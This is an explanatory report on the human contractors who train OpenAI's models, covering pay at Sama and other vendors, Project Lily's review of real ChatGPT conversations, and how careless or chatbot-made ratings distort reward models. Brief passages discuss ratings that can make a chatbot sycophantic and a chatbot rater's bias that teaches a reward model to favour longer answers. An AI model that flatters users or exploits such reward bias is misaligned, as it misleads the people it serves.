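The cut was modest. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the 31 people Invisible let go were no more than about 16% of its OpenAI trainers. Business Insider presented this as OpenAI trimming its workforce after hiring 1,000 people, but it had no evidence that the 31 came from that group, and a reduction at one vendor is weak evidence about the total.

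Reuters' later reporting on OpenAI's methods helps explain such cuts. A source familiar with the process said the company's "Human Data Team" works with trainers from Invisible and other vendors on dozens of experiments at a time, such as reducing false answers or improving writing style. A company that works this way will regularly need people for some projects and no longer need them for others. Pedraza told Reuters in 2024 that over 1,000 contract workers served OpenAI. That number is similar to Semafor's, but it describes a later workforce, and it is unclear whether he meant only Invisible's workers.

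### The forecast about basic coding

Albergotti expected the programmers' work to change software development as much as heavy equipment had changed construction. He predicted that GitHub's Copilot, which used Codex to complete lines of code, would become "more like an autopilot", taking over some of the rote work and eventually eliminating some coding jobs.

But he also wrote that OpenAI was highly likely to hit major roadblocks, as tends to happen in AI. Self-driving cars, for example, had seemed imminent in 2013 and still looked distant ten years later.

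The forecast was right about the technology, and the objection was wrong. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market prospectus that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The average engineer there contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, so typing out code is no longer much of a constraint. The amount of useful software may not have grown as much, because a model can produce long programs as easily as short ones.

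Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's latest model, concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved, and finds no significant acceleration in the research overall. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

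AI agents still have limits, but these are well beyond basic coding. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a model after its training). Such tasks would challenge a specialist at an AI company, whereas the contractors Albergotti wrote about in 2023 typically had no computer science degree or advanced knowledge of coding.

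The prediction about jobs is harder to judge, partly because a handful of lost positions would be enough to make "some coding jobs" true. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although the title of their study begins "No Widespread Displacement". A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to other causes. Both studies cover many occupations, so their results are compatible with AI having closed off some entry-level programming work but can't show that it did.

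Training work came to require more expertise. Ivan Zhang, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Reuters in 2024 that undergraduates had been enough to teach his company's models a year earlier, but that it now used licensed physicians and accountants. Turing also expanded beyond code. Semafor reported that when a client wants a model to improve in some field, the firm hires hundreds of specialists to write questions and answers. A chemist, for example, might write a question about a molecule, answer it, and continue for about ten rounds. It is unclear from these reports what happened to the programmers Semafor wrote about.

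### How OpenAI trained its later coding models

In 2025, OpenAI reused the Codex name for an agent that carries out programming tasks on its own. Its model, codex-1, was a version of o3 that OpenAI (2025) said it had trained by reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks in a variety of environments. The company wanted code that matched human style and people's preferences for pull requests, which are proposed changes that other programmers review before accepting. It also wanted the model to follow instructions exactly and keep running tests until the code passed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) gives nearly the same description of GPT-5-Codex, released that September.

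Hanson Wang and Alexander Embiricos of the Codex team said on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI Codex Team*, that they had extended the training tasks beyond competitive programming, where problems are short and self-contained, to match what software engineers need. The resulting agent could work alone for up to 30 minutes.

Reinforcement learning differs from the method the 2023 report suggested. A model that imitates contractors' solutions is unlikely to become much better than the contractors. With reinforcement learning, a model can try many solutions and learn from those that work, including some that no contractor would have thought of. Code suits this method because a computer can test the answers without anyone reading them. OpenAI has not said what it rewarded, but passing tests is an obvious candidate.

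The process still depended on people, because a model can only learn human style and preferences from something people wrote or judged, whether that was contractors' ratings, the work of OpenAI's own engineers or the record of accepted changes on public projects. Human trainers had also contributed to o3 itself.

OpenAI does not appear to have published anything connecting these models' ability to the contractors of 2022 and 2023. Its descriptions of how it trained codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex mention neither contractors nor written explanations. The earlier work could still have had an effect, for example if it taught older models to reason through a problem before writing code and OpenAI then built on that. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the contractors' data, and it has published no such comparison.

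## Pay, working conditions and checks on the work

The lowest reported pay for work on OpenAI's models is less than $2 an hour, for Kenyans who labeled violent and sexual text. Americans who helped train ChatGPT earned $15 or more, and the vendor Invisible Technologies has paid up to $40. These wages are for different jobs in different countries, so an average would not be meaningful.

### Pay by job

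The American pay figure comes from two contractors whom NBC News interviewed in May 2023. TechSpot, summarizing the interviews, reported that they earned "$15 per hour and up", without benefits. It also applied the $15 to all of OpenAI's 1,000 or so contractors, including those in Latin America and Eastern Europe, but interviews with two Americans aren't enough to establish that. The pay helped one of the two, Alexej Savreux, get out of homelessness. The other, Jatin Kumar, had a computer science degree and saw the job as a chance to contribute to generative AI.

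Reuters reported in September 2024 that Invisible paid as much as $40 an hour, depending on the worker's location and the difficulty of the work. Invisible also trains models for OpenAI's competitors, so it is unclear how many people on OpenAI projects earned close to that maximum. Other firms paid specialists more. Labelbox offered up to $200 an hour for subjects such as quantum physics, but its rates for basic topics started at $15.

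| Job | Workers | Hourly pay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling violent and sexual text for a filter, 2021–22 | Employees of Sama in Kenya | About $1.32 to $2 after tax | Payslips and interviews, from Perrigo |
| Improving ChatGPT's answers, 2023 | Contractors in the United States | $15 and up | Two contractors, via TechSpot |
| Training models for several AI companies, 2024 | Invisible's contractors worldwide | Up to $40 | Reuters |

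The lowest American rate is more than seven times the highest Kenyan one. The Kenyan figures are after tax and the others probably aren't, and a dollar buys more in Nairobi than in Kansas City, but neither difference is large enough to explain the gap.

### The Sama contract

Sama is a San Francisco firm that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data. Its workers had a different task from the trainers'. They labeled examples of toxic text so that OpenAI could train a program to detect it. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, many of them graphic. Around three dozen workers labeled them in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the labels contributed to a detector it later built into ChatGPT, and to its efforts to remove toxic text from training data.

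Most of the workers were junior labelers called agents. According to three employees, an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. Agents also received a monthly bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. After tax, they earned at least $1.32 an hour, or $1.44 if they beat every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could take home up to $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

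Sama disputed much of this:

| | Employees and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two employees had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

The first column's pay figures are better supported, at least for agents, because Perrigo had seen payslips and Sama would not say which roles earned the top of its range. The workload is harder to settle because the higher numbers come from three anonymous employees. A worker has about two minutes per passage at 250 passages a shift and nearly eight minutes at 70, and some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. All four employees Perrigo interviewed described lasting psychological harm.

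OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the difference was not all profit. Still, OpenAI paid about as much for an hour of Kenyan labeling as its American contractors earned, which suggests that what a client pays is a poor guide to what workers earn.

OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counseling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content and let them refuse work without a penalty. If OpenAI did believe this and the employees' accounts are accurate, it either did not check these conditions or checked them badly.

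In February 2022, Sama began a separate project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, apparently for something other than ChatGPT. A billing document listed some of the 1,400 sample images under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened the files. Within weeks, Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule.

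Employees said their managers also attributed the cancellation to a critical Time article about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labelers moved to lower-paid projects without the explicit-content bonus, and others lost their jobs. One labeler told Perrigo that the workers had objected to the cancellation because the job was how they provided for their families.

### The InstructGPT satisfaction survey

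The InstructGPT labelers seem to have been much happier. In an anonymous survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair.

However, about half of the roughly 40 labelers did not reply. The share satisfied with their pay could be anywhere from 43% (17 people), if everyone who didn't reply was unhappy with it, to 95%, if they were all satisfied.

The survey also came from OpenAI, the client, so a labeler who hoped for more work might hesitate to complain, even anonymously, on a team that small. Whether pay seems fair depends on the alternatives, so the answers don't show how much the labelers earned. Many of the respondents were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and someone in Dhaka may reasonably call a wage fair that would be unacceptable in Kansas City.

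OpenAI quite possibly treated these labelers well. The Kenyan accounts come from people who did a different job for a different employer, so they would not contradict this.

### How OpenAI and its vendors divide the work

OpenAI's Human Data Team designs the experiments, and vendors supply most of the people. According to a source who spoke to Reuters, some experiments run on OpenAI's own tools and others on the vendors'. If an AI company wants better answers about Swedish history, the vendor Invisible looks for people with a relevant degree, so the AI company doesn't have to manage hundreds of trainers. Pedraza, Invisible's founder, said in 2024 that it had 5,000 specialists and graduates in over 100 countries. He also said training was its clients' second-largest cost, after computing power, though his company sells that service.

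Pedraza said that over 1,000 contract workers served OpenAI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cites an internal document as evidence that OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. The workforce has probably grown a great deal since Semafor's report, but the published figures count different things, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. It is also unclear how many of the 10,000 were working at once.

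Secrecy is common in this kind of work. In an interview carried by NPR Illinois (2023), the journalist Josh Dzieza said that companies give their projects code names and tell annotators not to discuss their jobs, even with coworkers. The OpenAI contractors who spoke to Cox asked for anonymity because they weren't permitted to talk to the press. Contractors do ask one another for advice in Slack channels, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to verify claims about pay, and probably hard for workers to find out what others earn.

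As vendors recruited more experienced people, OpenAI also began asking for work from their previous jobs. Storyboard18 reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had used a company presentation to ask contractors to describe past tasks and upload the actual files they had produced. It told them to remove confidential and personal information first, with a tool intended for this. Legal experts warned that the arrangement relied on contractors to recognize what was confidential. A former accountant, for instance, might delete a client's name from a spreadsheet but leave figures that a competitor would recognize. OpenAI declined to comment.

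### Project Lily

ChatGPT's first trainers invented conversations. In Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ones. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes the project from instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and real users' prompts. A contractor chooses a task on a dashboard and then goes through three steps:

1. Read a real user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation with ChatGPT.
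2. Summarize what the user seems to be asking for.
3. Rate and critique several answers that ChatGPT generated.

The rating depends on the second step. Suppose a user pastes in an email to a landlord and adds only "too harsh?" One contractor may read this as a request for an opinion, and another as a request for a gentler draft. The second contractor would then rate a full rewrite of the email higher than the first would. The summaries let someone checking the work tell a difference of interpretation from a careless rating.

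Under one guide, answers should be written in a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. The contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. Although the ratings used for this can also make a model more sycophantic, the training could work if the contractors apply the guide even when they enjoy a flattering answer.

The dashboard does not show usernames, but it sometimes displays a "user memories summary" above the prompt that describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and, in some cases, where they may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself, so they evidently did not expect a human reader. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea contractors were analyzing their conversations.

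OpenAI replied that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, before contractors see them. The company acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. In its description of the filter, it lists unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references among the things the model can miss. For example, the filter might miss "I'm the only midwife on the island," which identifies someone as well as a phone number does but looks like an ordinary sentence. The filter can also remove too much, and a contractor can't easily judge a reply to a family argument if it is no longer clear who said what.

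The guide tells contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns. Escalation may stop personal information from spreading further, but at least one contractor has already read it by then.

Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court that the company that collects the data must inform users. For ChatGPT conversations, that would be OpenAI, whichever vendor employs the readers. The ruling does not by itself show that OpenAI has failed to inform users.

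OpenAI is not alone in this. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

### Checking the contractors

Some contractors are hired to review the work of others, and part of their job is to catch people who use AI. All three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed for his later article said reviewers may not use AI themselves. An internal document extends this ban to Grammarly and machine translation, and also bans GPTZero and other AI detectors as unreliable.

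Reviewers therefore rely on their own judgment. They look for repetitive wording, work that arrives very quickly, and punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes. The document tells them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and not to tell the contractor why they are suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

A single clue is not enough to identify AI use. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submissions were written with AI, and that a certain sign appears in 80 of those and in 45, or 5%, of the honest ones. More than a third of the submissions with that sign would then be honest. The secrecy rule makes such mistakes harder to correct, since a worker who never learns the reason can't offer an innocent explanation. Speed is an especially awkward clue because vendors such as Invisible have also judged contractors on how much they get done.

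Two of the three contractors said people had lost their work for using AI, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another contractor had used AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for the vendor Mercor, which said its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026). These accounts don't show what share of contractors use AI, and a count of dismissals would leave out those who hide it well.

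The ban doesn't conflict with how OpenAI trained the original ChatGPT. OpenAI gave those trainers model-written suggestions itself, so it knew they were in the data. When a contractor secretly pastes in a chatbot's critique, the company doesn't get the human judgment it paid for. Cox also mentions model collapse, in which models get worse after further training on AI-generated text.

The extra writing in Project Lily probably discourages contractors from answering at random but encourages them to use chatbots. A contractor who only has to pick the better of two answers can click at random in a second, and no one can tell from the click alone. A summary and a critique are harder to fake that way, but a chatbot can write both.

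### What careless rating does to the data

Some bad ratings are deliberate. A contractor who had trained models for various AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. Cox does not specifically link the contractor to OpenAI. Slashdot quotes the contractor as explaining that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse."

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. If 10% of all choices are random, the measured preference falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. If 10% are reversed, meaning the rater picks the answer a careful person would have rejected, it falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. A reversed choice lowers the measured preference twice as much as a random one, so 20% random choices would also give 74%.

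A reward model trained on these choices would still score A above B, but by less. Under the formula OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the gap between the two scores would ideally be 1.39 with careful raters, 1.21 with the random choices and 1.05 with the reversed ones. Training would then push the chatbot less strongly toward answers like A.

The contractor doubted that one person's sabotage made much difference when hundreds of others were also rating. That is right for a single saboteur. If one of 300 equally active raters reverses every choice, 80% becomes 79.8%.

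Contractors who let a chatbot choose for them could do more harm, because their errors may all be biased in the same direction. For example, the chatbot might always pick the longer of two answers.

| Choices | When careful raters prefer A 80% of the time | When they prefer A 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 55% |
| 10% random | 77% | 54.5% |
| 10% reversed | 74% | 54% |
| 10% made by the chatbot | 72% | 49.5% |

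In the last cell, the majority has switched to the long answer. Random or reversed choices can't cause that switch at a 10% rate, however close the preference is, because they only pull the result toward an even split. A shared bias can push the result past an even split, and the reward model would then learn to favor the long answer, even though most careful people liked it less.
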